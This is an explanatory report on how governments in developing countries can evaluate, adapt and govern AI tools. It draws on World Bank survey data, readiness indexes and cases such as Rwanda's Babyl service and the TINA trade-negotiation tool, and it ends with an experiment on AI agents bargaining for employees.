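# Technical Capacity in Developing-Country Governments: Evaluating, Adapting and Governing AI Tools

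## What it means for officials to evaluate, adapt and govern an AI tool

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) in government, technical capacity is a public institution's ability to evaluate, adapt and govern AI tools with people and procedures it controls. An AI tool is a product that runs on one or more AI models, such as a chatbot, a risk score or a program that searches treaties. Governments in developing countries already use such tools. Kenya's judiciary uses one to assign court cases to mediators, and federal auditors in Brazil use others to choose which municipalities to examine for corruption. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), governments often hold the data that AI tools need but usually lack the expertise to build the tools, so most have to buy them.

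Officials evaluate an AI tool by testing whether it works for the people it will serve and in the conditions it will face. They adapt it by changing the tool, its data or its setting so that it works locally. They govern it by setting, monitoring and enforcing the terms on which their institution buys and uses it, and by stopping its use when necessary. They can do all of this without building a model. According to the World Bank, the skills agencies need most are understanding how users work, "evaluating vendor claims" and connecting government data to AI tools safely. A vendor is a company or other body that supplies a tool or its underlying model, whether or not it charges.

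An invented example shows what evaluating, adapting and governing an AI tool involve. A foreign company offers the health ministry of a low-income country a symptom-checking chatbot, free for two years. A patient describes her symptoms on a phone, and the chatbot advises her to rest at home, visit a clinic or go to hospital at once. According to the company's test report, the chatbot gave correct advice in 94 percent of 2,000 written cases. The minister wants an answer within a month.

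### Does it work for these patients?

Someone in the ministry has to read that test report and notice what is missing from it, such as who wrote the 2,000 cases, in which language and about which diseases, and what the company counted as correct.

The ministry can learn very little from the score alone. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot, and 20 of them need a hospital that day while the other 980 can safely stay at home. A program that told everyone to stay at home would score 98 percent, higher than the company's product, but would miss all 20 people who needed a hospital. The ministry therefore needs to know how many of the 20 the chatbot catches and how many of the 980 it sends to hospital unnecessarily. Each person sent unnecessarily loses a bus fare and a day's wages and takes up a nurse's time.

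Officials also need to know how well a tool performs on their own population. The World Bank collected several cases of medical tools that performed poorly when used in another country. Researchers tested a UK AI model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 on Vietnamese data, and its performance dropped sharply because the patients differed so much. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Good results in the country of origin would not have revealed either problem.

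A tool's ability to handle local languages is harder to judge from a distance. The Bank cites a 2025 finding that ChatGPT recognised only 10 to 20 percent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak, but it also notes that newer models are getting better at languages such as Mali's 13 official ones. An old figure can therefore make the current version look better or worse than it is. The ministry has to test the version on offer in the country's own languages, on the phones its patients own, and compare the advice with what experienced nurses would have given.

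### What lies beneath the chatbot

Suppose the ministry does this and the results are mixed. The chatbot does well in the capital. In the north, where people speak another language, it misreads common complaints, and everywhere it recommends a blood test that no rural clinic offers. Before anyone can fix these faults, officials have to know where they come from, because an AI tool is built on several other products.

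The World Bank illustrates the arrangement with a Brazilian maize farmer who photographs a diseased plant and sends the picture to a chatbot. She sees only the application, which passes her question to a model trained on large collections of text and images about crops. Data centres, possibly in another country, run the model on specialised chips. The Bank counts five layers (applications, models, data, infrastructure and hardware) but acknowledges that there is no agreed number. Four of them matter to the health ministry from day to day.

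| Layer | What it is in the symptom checker | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The screens, voice line and rules that turn a patient's words into a question and the reply into advice | The vendor |
| Model | The trained program that produces the reply | Often another company, probably American or Chinese |
| Cloud service | Rented computers that run the model and store conversations | A large cloud provider, under contract to the vendor |
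| Local data | Treatment guidelines, clinic lists, drug stocks, records of past consultations | The ministry, except that new conversations pile up with the vendor unless the agreement provides otherwise |

The ministry controls only part of one row, and the vendor may not control much more. If the model's maker replaces it with a new version, the advice can change even though neither the ministry nor the vendor has changed anything. The ministry's trial will then have tested a product that patients no longer use.

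An open-weight model loosens this dependence because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, and run or modify it on their own or rented machines. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are examples. With a proprietary model such as Anthropic's Claude, outsiders send a question over the internet and get back an answer. An open-source model comes with more than the weights, usually including the code and sometimes the training data. With the weights alone, a ministry can keep using a version it has tested for years, and the maker cannot recall the copy. But the ministry still cannot inspect the medical texts the model learned from, and it has to find the machines and the people to run it. The supply of new open models is not assured either. The World Bank reports that their share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40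 percent in 2025.

### Fixing what does not work

The problem with the unavailable blood test is probably in the application and the local data. The vendor can connect the chatbot to the national treatment guidelines and a list of what each clinic offers, if the ministry has such a list in usable form. The language fault is deeper, in the model, and correcting it may take new training data or a different model.

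Officials can sometimes adapt an AI tool without changing its software. The World Bank describes a tool that screened photographs for an eye complication of diabetes. It rejected more than 20 percent of the pictures nurses took because the light in their clinics did not match the light in its training images. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics. Lamps and a faster connection would have helped adapt the tool to the clinics. In the invented country, where many patients own only a basic phone, the most useful change might be a voice line. People in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia can already dial a local number for a service called Ask Viamo Anything, ask a question aloud and hear a spoken answer.

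Officials need to identify the fault, know who can correct it, and test the tool again afterwards, but they do not have to make these changes themselves.

### Setting terms and enforcing them

When the ministry is ready to sign, it needs contract terms even if the product is free. The terms should state who keeps the patients' conversations, whether the company may train new models on them, and how much notice it must give before changing the model. They should also set the number of missed emergencies that leads the ministry to suspend the service, and name an official who can order the suspension at any time, including weekends. Monitoring the service takes more work than writing the terms. Someone has to check the error figures every month, because models drift, meaning their performance declines as conditions in use move away from the data they learned from.

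A vendor that charges nothing usually benefits in some other way. Babylon Health, a British company, ran a service in Rwanda called Babyl. At an event reported on by INSEAD, a business school, Babylon's Mobasher Butt said a big part of the company's story was "demonstrating to investors that our model can work everywhere". A ministry that helps a company demonstrate this is giving it something valuable and can ask for something in return.

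Babyl also shows why terms have to cover the end of a service. It was a telemedicine service rather than a chatbot, offering consultations with nurses and doctors by mobile phone, but the ministry was in a similar position. allAfrica reported that the company signed a ten-year partnership with the government in March 2020. By August 2023 its parent company was failing, and The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) describes the health minister meeting Babyl's managing director on 7 August to work out a contingency plan. According to ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, the parent's bankruptcy then forced the service, which had 2.8 million Rwandan users, to close.

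Poor quality does not explain the closure. ICTworks also describes a study that used standardised patients, people trained to present the same complaint to every provider, in which the telemedicine clinicians prescribed 15 to 40 percent fewer unnecessary drugs. A service that passes its evaluation can still close, and an agreement with seven years left gives a ministry little protection if its partner goes bankrupt. The ministry is better prepared if it already has a usable copy of the records and has decided who will answer the calls.

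### Three terms from bargaining

Economists have names for what weakens the ministry in these talks.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other about what they are trading. A used-car seller, for example, knows the condition of the gearbox, which the buyer can't judge by looking at the car. Here the company knows how its chatbot failed in other countries, while the ministry has only a score of 94 percent.

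An outside option is what a party can do if it walks away from a deal, and a better one strengthens its bargaining position. An employee asking for a raise has a good outside option if she already has another job offer. The ministry's outside option might be a rival chatbot, a telephone line staffed by nurses, or carrying on as before.

A buyer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost more than accepting worse terms. Someone who has kept fifteen years of family photographs in one online album will probably pay when the monthly fee doubles. After two free years, the ministry's nurses will know only this chatbot, and its records may exist only in the vendor's format. The World Bank uses "technological lock-in" more broadly, for whole societies that keep an old technology, such as the QWERTY keyboard, because of sunk costs and habit, but the narrower sense, involving one buyer and one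 supplier, is the one that matters in a negotiation.

Technical capacity affects all of these, but at different speeds. One competent tester can remove much of the information asymmetry in a few weeks. Building a credible outside option may take years and depends partly on who else is selling.

### What technical capacity is not

General AI literacy is the skill most easily mistaken for technical capacity. By the World Bank's description, an AI-literate official knows the technology's strengths and limits, can tell which tasks suit it and can make sense of its answers. The Bank wants such literacy across the whole civil service. In India, more than 1.3 million officials have completed AI-related courses on iGOT Karmayogi, a government platform. These officials may well know that chatbots invent facts, but deciding how many consultations a trial needs, or whether three missed emergencies in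 200 are bad luck or a defect, takes different training. A ministry needs only a few people with that training.

A government can have a published AI strategy, with a chapter on health, while employing nobody who can read a vendor's test report. South Africa's communications department failed at a simpler check. It published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, and the news outlet News24 then found that some of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist, as ITWeb (2026) reported. The government withdrew the draft on 26 April. At least 10 percent of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted his department had failed to spot them. This was one department's lapse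 and does not show how capable the country's engineers or universities are. But the draft proposed several new AI watchdogs, and auditing a vendor is much harder than looking up a reference.

The existence of a law also doesn't show whether it protects people in practice. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines a widely used scoring system for national cybersecurity capacity, which relies on workshops with officials, regulators, industry and civil society groups. Albayaydh and Flechais point out that Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, yet a domestic worker in Amman may not know that the living-room camera streams to someone else's phone, or whom she could complain to.

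Computing power inside a country is useful, but it needs people to run it. When Senegal launched a national cloud in 2026, its plans included training 200 cloud engineers, and Alibaba Cloud Academy, the Chinese company's training arm, was a partner in the wider skills programme (TechAfrica News, 2026). The Science for Africa Foundation (2026) found a similar problem in research institutions, which draw on the same pool of specialists as ministries. From 67 usable submissions, it put the institutions' readiness for computing-heavy science at 40.1 percent and blamed weaknesses in skills, procurement and governance as well as scarce hardware.

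"AI sovereignty", in the sense of owning every layer, is a larger ambition that hardly any state could meet. The stated aim of Senegal's earlier state data centre was "guaranteeing Senegalese digital sovereignty", according to DatacenterDynamics, but a Chinese loan financed it and Huawei supplied equipment and technical support, as Communications Today reported. The Indian company Sarvam AI trained two large models entirely inside India, but its government support included access to more than 4,000 chips from the American company NVIDIA. Even the United States depends on a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced chips. A data centre would let the health ministry control where patients' conversations are stored, but the ministry would still have to check whether the advice was right.

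### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank describes three paths for a country. It can adopt existing AI tools; adapt them to local languages, laws and needs, often by building on open models; or advance by building frontier models and the infrastructure that powers them. The health ministry adopts if it uses the chatbot unchanged and adapts if it has the tool reworked around national guidelines and northern languages. Advancing would mean a national attempt to train a leading model. The Bank expects the biggest benefits from adapting and considers advancing unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. Five American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

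Adopting a tool takes expertise, even though it is the first of the paths and the vendor supplies most of what the tool requires. The Bank warns that countries which only adopt may grow too dependent on outside providers and end up with applications that suit them badly. The ministry in the invented case needed its testers and its contract terms before it had adapted anything. Adopting and adapting are the subject here, and advancing comes in only where it changes what officials can do.

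## How unequal the capacity is between governments

The health ministry in the invented example needed a competent tester and someone to write its contract terms. Evidence on how many governments have such people is indirect, because the comparative studies cover procedures, laws and agencies rather than individual skills. The closest measure is a questionnaire that the World Bank sent to authorities in 129 economies for its *World Development Report 2026*. Digital agencies or their equivalents completed the core part in 57 of them, of which 12 were low-income, 12 lower-middle-income, 16 upper-middle-income and 17 high-income. The Bank dates their answers on AI licences to early 2026.

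### What the digital agencies reported

Among the low- and lower-middle-income economies, 80 percent reported having only a basic system for evaluating how their AI tools perform, or none. More than half of the agencies surveyed had none. The Bank classes a system as basic if it monitors a project's progress and how much people use the tool. A ministry with such a system would know how many patients opened a symptom checker last month, but not how many emergencies it missed. Advanced systems use methods such as service quality assessments, cost-benefit analyses and independent audits.

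Some of this gap may come from low use. An agency with no AI tools to evaluate might well give the same answer as one that runs five and checks none of them. The group is also small, with only 24 economies, so a single one moves the result by about four percentage points.

Non-response probably has the opposite effect, making the reported gap smaller than the real one. In 72 of the 129 economies nobody completed the core questionnaire, and the agencies with the fewest staff were presumably the least likely to find time for it. Surveys of individual officials can leave out the poorest countries altogether. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) presents a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, none of them low-income.

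The World Bank's survey also shows that few officials in poorer countries have approved AI tools to practise on. No low-income government in the sample gave its civil servants licences for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and only a third of lower-middle-income governments had enterprise licences. In the two poorer income groups, 17 percent of governments had formal guidelines for using such tools, compared with 54 percent in the two richer groups. Another 48 percent of the poorer governments were drafting guidelines.

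Many officials use AI without guidance. The Bank cites a UNESCO survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, in which 44 percent had used AI tools in their work but only 9 percent had received any guidance. A digital agency can accurately describe its government's rules without knowing how the courts use AI.

### Counting agencies

It is easier to verify whether a country has a dedicated AI agency. The World Bank's count covers 176 countries.

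| Income group | Countries counted | Share with a dedicated AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 10% |
| Lower-middle | 38 | 29% |
| Upper-middle | 49 | 24% |
| High | 69 | 39% |

Low-income countries are clearly behind, with two agencies among 20 countries. But lower-middle-income countries are slightly ahead of upper-middle-income countries, and most rich countries have no such agency either.

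Many rich governments give the work to bodies they already have. According to the OECD's *Adopting and Governing AI in Government*, 30 of 36 OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector. An existing ministry can count as such an institution. Singapore has no single AI regulator. Its financial, competition and privacy authorities apply AI principles in their own fields, while a separate safety institute works on testing methods.

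A new agency may have little capacity. Bangladesh's draft AI policy provides for a central regulator, an oversight committee, an implementation unit and an innovation fund, none of which was operating when the Bank wrote its report. Egypt relies partly on its data protection centre, which opened only in late 2025, to audit AI systems. The Bank uses the term "AI-washing" for institutions that governments set up without the resources to change anything in practice.

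### Laws and their enforcement

Data protection is a better area for comparing rules with practice, because almost all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database on digital trade have a data protection law. Forty-three of the economies require organisations to tell people when an automated decision affects them.

The World Bank's *Global Regulations, Institutional Development, and Market Authorities Perspective Toolkit* compared the laws, institutions and enforcement of 52 countries with a minimum package of good practice, using data collected between April and December 2024 through an online survey and direct contact with their data protection authorities. Only seven countries met the minimum on all three. Laws were the strongest area, and all 52 countries had adopted ten of the legal practices on the Bank's list. Enforcement fell below the minimum in every income group. Authorities used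 fewer powers than the law gave them, and many collected figures on complaints without publishing them.

When the Bank asked authorities whether they agreed that their budgets were sufficient for handling complaints, investigating, hiring and training, 43 percent in low-income countries strongly disagreed, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Agencies in rich and poor countries alike have a reason to call their budgets too small, so that doesn't explain the difference. The small sample is a bigger problem, because 52 countries in four income groups can't include many low-income authorities, and two or three different answers might shift the 43 percent considerably.

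Rich countries have similar weaknesses. The Italian regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing the data of people in Italy. When the Bank wrote its report, nobody had enforced the fine and the company had not deleted the data. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, found in 2022 that regulators in fields from health to finance lacked AI-specific knowledge and skills.

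The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, released the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The index compares 135 countries. The center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that laws, strategies and international commitments are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools that should support them.

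The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found that 39 percent of the countries it assessed had a national AI strategy and that most of these strategies were not enforceable. Strategies have spread since, and their number is growing fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Poorer countries therefore appear to be catching up if one counts only strategies.

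The United Nations has also convened the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 independent scientists and experts from all UN regions. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also says that good policy depends on scientific evidence, but governments that wait until the science is settled may have missed their chance to act. This problem is worst for governments that cannot inspect or audit the tools they depend on. They have to wait for someone else to find a fault, and the finding may concern patients quite unlike their own.

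### What a high rank is worth

Newspapers usually report a country's capacity as its place in a ranking. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British think tank Oxford Insights, is one of the best known. Its 2025 edition scores 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars.

The Philippines rose seven places to 49th in the Government AI Readiness Index. It scored low on AI infrastructure and resilience (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*), but its best result by far was 84.5 out of 100 for policy capacity (Context.ph, 2026, *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking*). Georgia, in 84th place, has almost the opposite profile, with 19 points for policy capacity and 74 for governance (Shiraliyeva, 2026, *Oxford Insights determines Georgia's AI readiness level*). Averaging these scores into one rank hides which areas each government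 would need to improve.

Published plans weigh heavily in these scores. India came 27th, and The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* lists Oxford Insights' reasons: new governance guidelines, plans for a national AI governance group, nearly $1.3 billion for AI infrastructure over five years, and hosting the 2026 AI summit. None of these shows whether an Indian ministry can check a vendor's test results.

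The Responsible AI index has a similar weakness. It ranks Nigeria 38th in the world and first in Africa, partly for its work on AI literacy. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026) cites commitments in the country's 2025 AI strategy, but a commitment to train people doesn't show that anyone has been trained yet.

The absolute scores in that index are more informative than the ranks. Jordan came 49th of 135 countries with 40.46 points out of 100, according to Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* (2026), so 64 percent of the countries scored even lower. A country can also rank in the top half and still have cases like that of the domestic worker in Amman who does not know whom to complain to about a camera.

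The UN's E-Government Survey covers all 193 member states and has a longer record, but it measures digital government in general. The share of the world's population living in countries that lag in digital government fell from 45.0 percent in 2022 to 22.4 percent in 2024 (United Nations, 2024).

World Bank researchers compared the survey's index with practical tests in 166 countries. They put citizens' questions about 20 public services to four leading language models, which did better on countries with high UN scores. They also had automated software agents try to navigate government websites, and the UN score predicted the agents' success much less well. The researchers concluded that most of the variation came from specific choices in how each government had built its portal. A general index of digital maturity can easily miss such engineering decisions, and the ability to test an AI tool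 is at least as specialised.

### India, Brazil, Rwanda and Tuvalu

Governments in developing countries have very different resources. Brazil's federal portal, gov.br, has more than 156 million registered users and offers over 4,000 services. The World Bank credits the platform to strong ownership by qualified in-house teams. Brazil and India can assign engineers to examine a vendor's product, and both are large enough markets that a vendor would not want to lose them.

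Small states may be missing from the data altogether. *Data Critique*, an analysis of an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index, explains that the compilers dropped any country with data for less than half of the indicators, including Tuvalu, Nauru, Palau, Dominica, Micronesia, North Korea and Monaco. They filled most gaps for the remaining countries with the average for the same region and income group, so a small island's score could partly reflect its neighbours' data. The 2025 edition covers more countries, but a state of around 10,000 people, like Tuvalu, will struggle to staff a team of AI specialists whatever its score.

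Income does not fully determine how well prepared a country is for AI. The World Bank compared countries' scores on the International Monetary Fund's 2023 AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation, with the scores their economic structure would predict. Twenty-four countries did better than predicted, and Rwanda was the only low-income country among them. This preparation did not protect Rwanda from the failure of a supplier, and the telemedicine service Babyl closed there when its British parent went bankrupt.

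Capacity also varies widely within a single government. The World Bank advises against judging readiness for a government as a whole, because a tax administration tends to have richer data and better systems than primary care clinics or local offices. A health ministry may have nobody to test a chatbot while the tax authority in the same government has been scoring returns for fraud for years, and national figures will not show this difference.

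### Which causes the evidence can separate

Low pay, small budgets, the lack of a legal mandate, a shortage of specialists and weak data could each explain why poorer governments have less capacity. The evidence can distinguish some of these explanations better than others.

A missing mandate is the least convincing explanation for limited capacity at data protection authorities, since most have a law and powers but leave some of those powers unused. A lack of rules is a more plausible constraint for AI. About 43 percent of respondents in low- and lower-middle-income economies told the World Bank that a lack of relevant policies, frameworks or standards was a key constraint on their government's use of AI.

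Staff numbers seem to matter in their own right. The World Bank found that some data protection authorities enforced successfully despite weaker laws, often because they had more staff for each case, although a high ratio of staff to cases may also mean that few people bring complaints. In the Bank's parallel study of consumer protection authorities, which covered 53 countries between March and June 2024, upper-middle-income countries had more staff per user of digital markets than high-income countries did. This suggests that staffing does not depend only on a country's wealth and that governments have some choice over it.

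Weak data alone cannot explain the gap. Governments around the world, including rich ones, name data quality and availability as the most common barrier to using AI. The problem may well be more severe in poorer countries. In Latin America and the Caribbean, two-thirds of the experts in one survey said their governments' information systems were only partly digitised. But poor records hinder the use of AI more than they hinder its evaluation. The health ministry, for example, could test its chatbot on a few hundred consultations that nurses had written down for the purpose.

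Specialists and pay are the hardest factors to tell apart, partly because of how the World Bank framed its questions. It gave agencies a list of eleven possible constraints, two of which concerned skills: a lack of talent to design and develop AI, and a lack of staff skills to use it. Neither covers the ability to evaluate a product that someone else has built, although the Bank argues that governments often mistake their talent shortage for a lack of people who can build models.

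It also lists compressed pay scales, rigid job categories and slow recruitment among the obstacles to hiring, but gives no cross-country figures for any of them. A post in a regulator's office could be empty because the salary was too low, the rules excluded the best applicant, or nobody in the country had the skill. The survey answers do not distinguish between these causes.

Most of these causes also tend to accompany low national income, and a one-time survey of 24 poorer economies is too small to separate them statistically. The survey also cannot establish whether money or skill is the tighter limit. Researchers would learn more by following the same agencies for several years, through a pay reform or a budget increase, and recording whether the agencies began to test their tools.

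## Unequal negotiations and what AI tools do to them

A government that has nobody to test a chatbot often has few people to send to international talks either. A negotiating asymmetry is a lasting difference between the parties in delegation size, legal and economic analysis, knowledge of past texts (what each side has signed or accepted before) and outside options. AI tools can supply some of the analysis and knowledge of past texts, but they help much less with delegation size and hardly at all with outside options.

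### How delegations differ

Delegations to the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, vary widely in size. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) lists three delegates each for Eritrea and Nicaragua and four for Trinidad and Tobago, against 2,950 for Turkey and 1,994 for Brazil. Climate talks can cover more than 120 agenda items in a few days and involve over 100,000 pages of material, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*. Three delegates dividing that agenda evenly would each have more than 40 items.

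Large headcounts are harder to interpret. Brazil gives some of its badges to non-governmental organisations, which inflates its total. Uganda registered 627 people and the United Kingdom 255. The United States is not a weak country, yet it sent no delegation. But a very small delegation is a constraint, because three people cannot attend four meetings at the same time.

The work of negotiating has also grown. Between the 2015 and 2024 climate summits, the number of broad agenda items rose by 21 percent and the number of official documents by 27 percent, UN Today reports. Trade agreements have changed even more. In a comparison by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the 1985 agreement between the United States and Israel has fewer than 8,000 words and deals mostly with tariffs and similar matters, while the 2004 agreement between the United States and Singapore has about 70,000 words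 and covers competition, e-commerce, intellectual property, investment, labour rights and the environment. A government negotiating such a text needs lawyers in all of these fields.

It needs economists too. The UN Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Saif Uddin Ahammad, a joint secretary at Bangladesh's commerce ministry, asked what would happen to his country if British and European duties on Indian textiles fell to zero. Answering him requires trade and tariff data for hundreds of products and an estimate of how buyers respond to price changes.

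Knowing past agreements helps negotiators because a country that has accepted a clause once finds it harder to call the same clause impossible later. A large ministry can identify these clauses from its files and through its long-serving lawyers. A small ministry may lose that knowledge when the official who negotiated the last agreement leaves.

A country's outside options often depend on who buys its exports. The World Bank's chapter *AI's Political Impact* shows that developing countries in Latin America send a disproportionate share of their goods to the United States. This dependence can shape their choices even if the stronger partner never makes a threat. The chapter's example is the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. States with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States were slower or stayed out.

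### How TINA works

The best-documented tool for negotiators from poorer countries is the Trade Intelligence and Negotiation Adviser (TINA), a free website from the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP). ESCAP conceived it in 2018 so that countries with few analysts could prepare for negotiations as well as larger economies do (Kravchenko, 2024, *Demonstration of Trade Intelligence and Negotiation Advisor (TINA) use for plastic substitutes*).

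The user enters the negotiating economy and its partner. TINA then uses records of what each exports to the other and to the world, along with three kinds of tariff: the maximum rate the partner has promised at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the ordinary rate it charges, and any lower rate it grants under a trade agreement. The user adjusts filters to get a list of products worth raising in the talks.

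| Setting | Effect on the list |
|---|---|
| Partner's imports | Keeps products that the partner buys from the world above a dollar value the user picks |
| Own exports | Keeps products that the user's country already sells to the world in some quantity |
| Tariff | Keeps products on which the partner's tariff is above a set percentage |
| Comparative advantage | Keeps products in which the user's country specialises |
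| Priority categories | Favours groups such as substitutes for plastic, which low trade volumes might otherwise remove |
| Defensiveness | Flags products that are among the partner's own main exports, where it may resist a cut |

Comparative advantage is usually measured by dividing a product's share of a country's exports by its share of world exports. If shirts make up 12 percent of a country's exports and 1 percent of world exports, the ratio is 12. A ratio above 1 indicates specialisation.

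TINA can then estimate what a tariff cut would be worth. Apart from trade flows and tariffs, the calculation needs an import demand elasticity, which is the percentage by which imports grow when their price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the partner buys $10 million of shirts from the user's country each year, charges a 10 percent tariff and has an elasticity of 2. If exporters keep their prices the same, removing the tariff lowers the price of $100 worth of shirts from $110 to $100, or about 9.1 percent. Imports then rise by about 18.2 percent, or $1.8 million, which economists call trade creation. TINA also estimates trade diversion, the sales the user's country gains when buyers switch from rival exporters whose goods still face the tariff.

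TINA's notes list several limits to these estimates. The simulation leaves out countries with missing data and may combine trade figures from one year with tariffs from a later one. It also treats products separately, so it cannot show effects that spread through the economy, such as a textile boom raising wages in other industries. The notes include a similar warning about the tariffs that the United States announced on most of the world on 2 April 2025. TINA simulated their effect on each country separately, so it did not account for the sales an exporter facing a 20 percent tariff might gain if its rivals faced 40 percent.

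An official can also use TINA to estimate what a country would lose if talks failed. TINA's *Who to negotiate with?* describes a scenario in which the user removes an existing trade agreement and sees the impact of the resulting higher tariffs. The estimate is useful, but it does not improve the country's outside option.

Little of this is AI in the usual sense. News reports have described TINA as AI-powered, but it selects products with filters and calculates the benefit with a standard economic formula. Even its module for comparing agreements looks for identical runs of six or more words. Kravchenko, an ESCAP economist, uses the term AI for Legal TINA, an extension that ESCAP launched in 2024. Negotiators can search Legal TINA for a phrase such as "plastic waste", compare the wording in existing agreements and see what other governments have accepted. They can also answer a series of questions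 to narrow down a clause. ESCAP's *Legal TINA Resources* traces much of the first version's guidance to a handbook on trade in crises and pandemics. The same page lists a World Bank database of 400 trade agreements from 1958 to 2023. Legal TINA therefore mainly gives ministries reference material that their own files lack.

### Who has used it, and with what result

Bangladesh is the clearest case. In 2021 its officials were using TINA to negotiate a free trade agreement with India, according to TRT World's *UN-developed online tool could be a game changer for trade negotiations*. Mia Mikic said it had helped them "close the distance" with better-prepared counterparts. Mikic was well informed but hardly neutral, having directed the ESCAP division responsible for TINA. In GovInsider's *UN's AI tool helps countries win trade deals*, she called it a possible "equaliser". The headline goes further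 than the interview, which gives no example of a country winning a deal with TINA.

Bangladesh was still investing in TINA five years later. UNDP reports that about 30 officials, analysts and members of the country's pool of trade negotiators met in Sylhet from 17 to 19 August 2026 to launch a customised version, with British funding. Bangladesh was preparing to leave the UN's list of least developed countries, which will change its preferential access to foreign markets. The new portal includes a model of the whole economy, so it can address the knock-on effects that the basic simulation leaves out. Kravchenko said negotiators had asked for the tool because "this saves them actual time".

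There is good evidence that officials use TINA to prepare. Neither UNDP's account nor the reports from 2021 mention a tariff cut or agreement that resulted from it. It would be hard to prove that TINA caused such a result, because nobody can rerun a trade negotiation without the tool, but a study could compare the requests officials drew up before and after consulting it. TINA may also be spreading to Africa. According to BusinessGhana's *Dealing with trade tensions*, ESCAP now works on it with the UN's Economic Commission for Africa.

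### Proposals for the WTO and trials in climate talks

AI tools to help poorer countries negotiate at the WTO remain largely a proposal. In *Leveraging AI to Enhance Trade Negotiations at the WTO*, a Commonwealth Secretariat paper, Zhuawu (2025) states that WTO negotiations had not yet incorporated AI. He suggests that developing countries use it to analyse past positions, forecast the effects of different strategies and translate documents. He also suggests limiting AI to particular stages of a negotiation, and wants Commonwealth countries and their trading partners to invest together in the technology and training.

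Zhuawu's main evidence is a business exercise by the negotiation consultant Keld Jensen. Two groups negotiating without AI strayed off topic and ran out of time. When one group used ChatGPT, the two sides agreed just before the deadline, and when both used it, they finished sooner on terms that benefited both. A single exercise can't separate the effect of the chatbot from differences between the groups. It also involved no secret instructions from a government and no parliament that had to approve the result.

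Zhuawu's other example is the Cognitive Trade Advisor, a program for searching and interpreting trade agreements. It came out of a partnership between UNCTAD and the Brazilian branch of the International Chamber of Commerce. In 2018 the partners planned for IBM Brazil to build a prototype and test it on talks between Canada and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Seven years later, Zhuawu presents the program as a model for others but cites no outcome from those talks.

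In July 2025 a group of climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn and used a program from ComplexChaos, a Silicon Valley startup, to generate questions, combine their inputs and find common ground. Afterwards 91 percent of participants reported insights they would otherwise have missed, and the organisers reported a 60 percent cut in coordination time. These figures come from a World Economic Forum article by the founders of ComplexChaos, who do not say how many people took part or how a similar group did without the program. The trial shows that delegates were willing to use the program and liked it.

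AGNES, an organisation that supports the African Group of Negotiators, launched its own tool in 2024. It summarises decisions from the UN climate talks on agriculture and finance, and anyone can use it. Each answer links to pages on the UN climate body's website, so a delegate can check the original before repeating a claim in a meeting. This matters for a small team with no specialist to catch mistakes. AGNES describes what the tool can do but gives no figures on its use.

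### Whether the tools level the field

The difficulty is that both sides can use AI tools. TINA is open to everyone, so an Indian official can enter Bangladesh as the negotiating country, choose ordinary settings and get a fair idea of the products Bangladesh will raise. UN Today reports that more and more delegations, particularly from developed countries, are equipping their negotiators with AI tools. A richer delegation can also combine a tool with better data and with analysts who know when its answer is wrong.

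Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other show how much model quality can matter. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the most realistic, because the goods and their owners were real. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100 and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then negotiated for them without human involvement. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

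In the mixed runs, people with the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals each than people with the weaker one, Haiku. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the mean price was $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructing an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so instructions did not make up for a weaker model.

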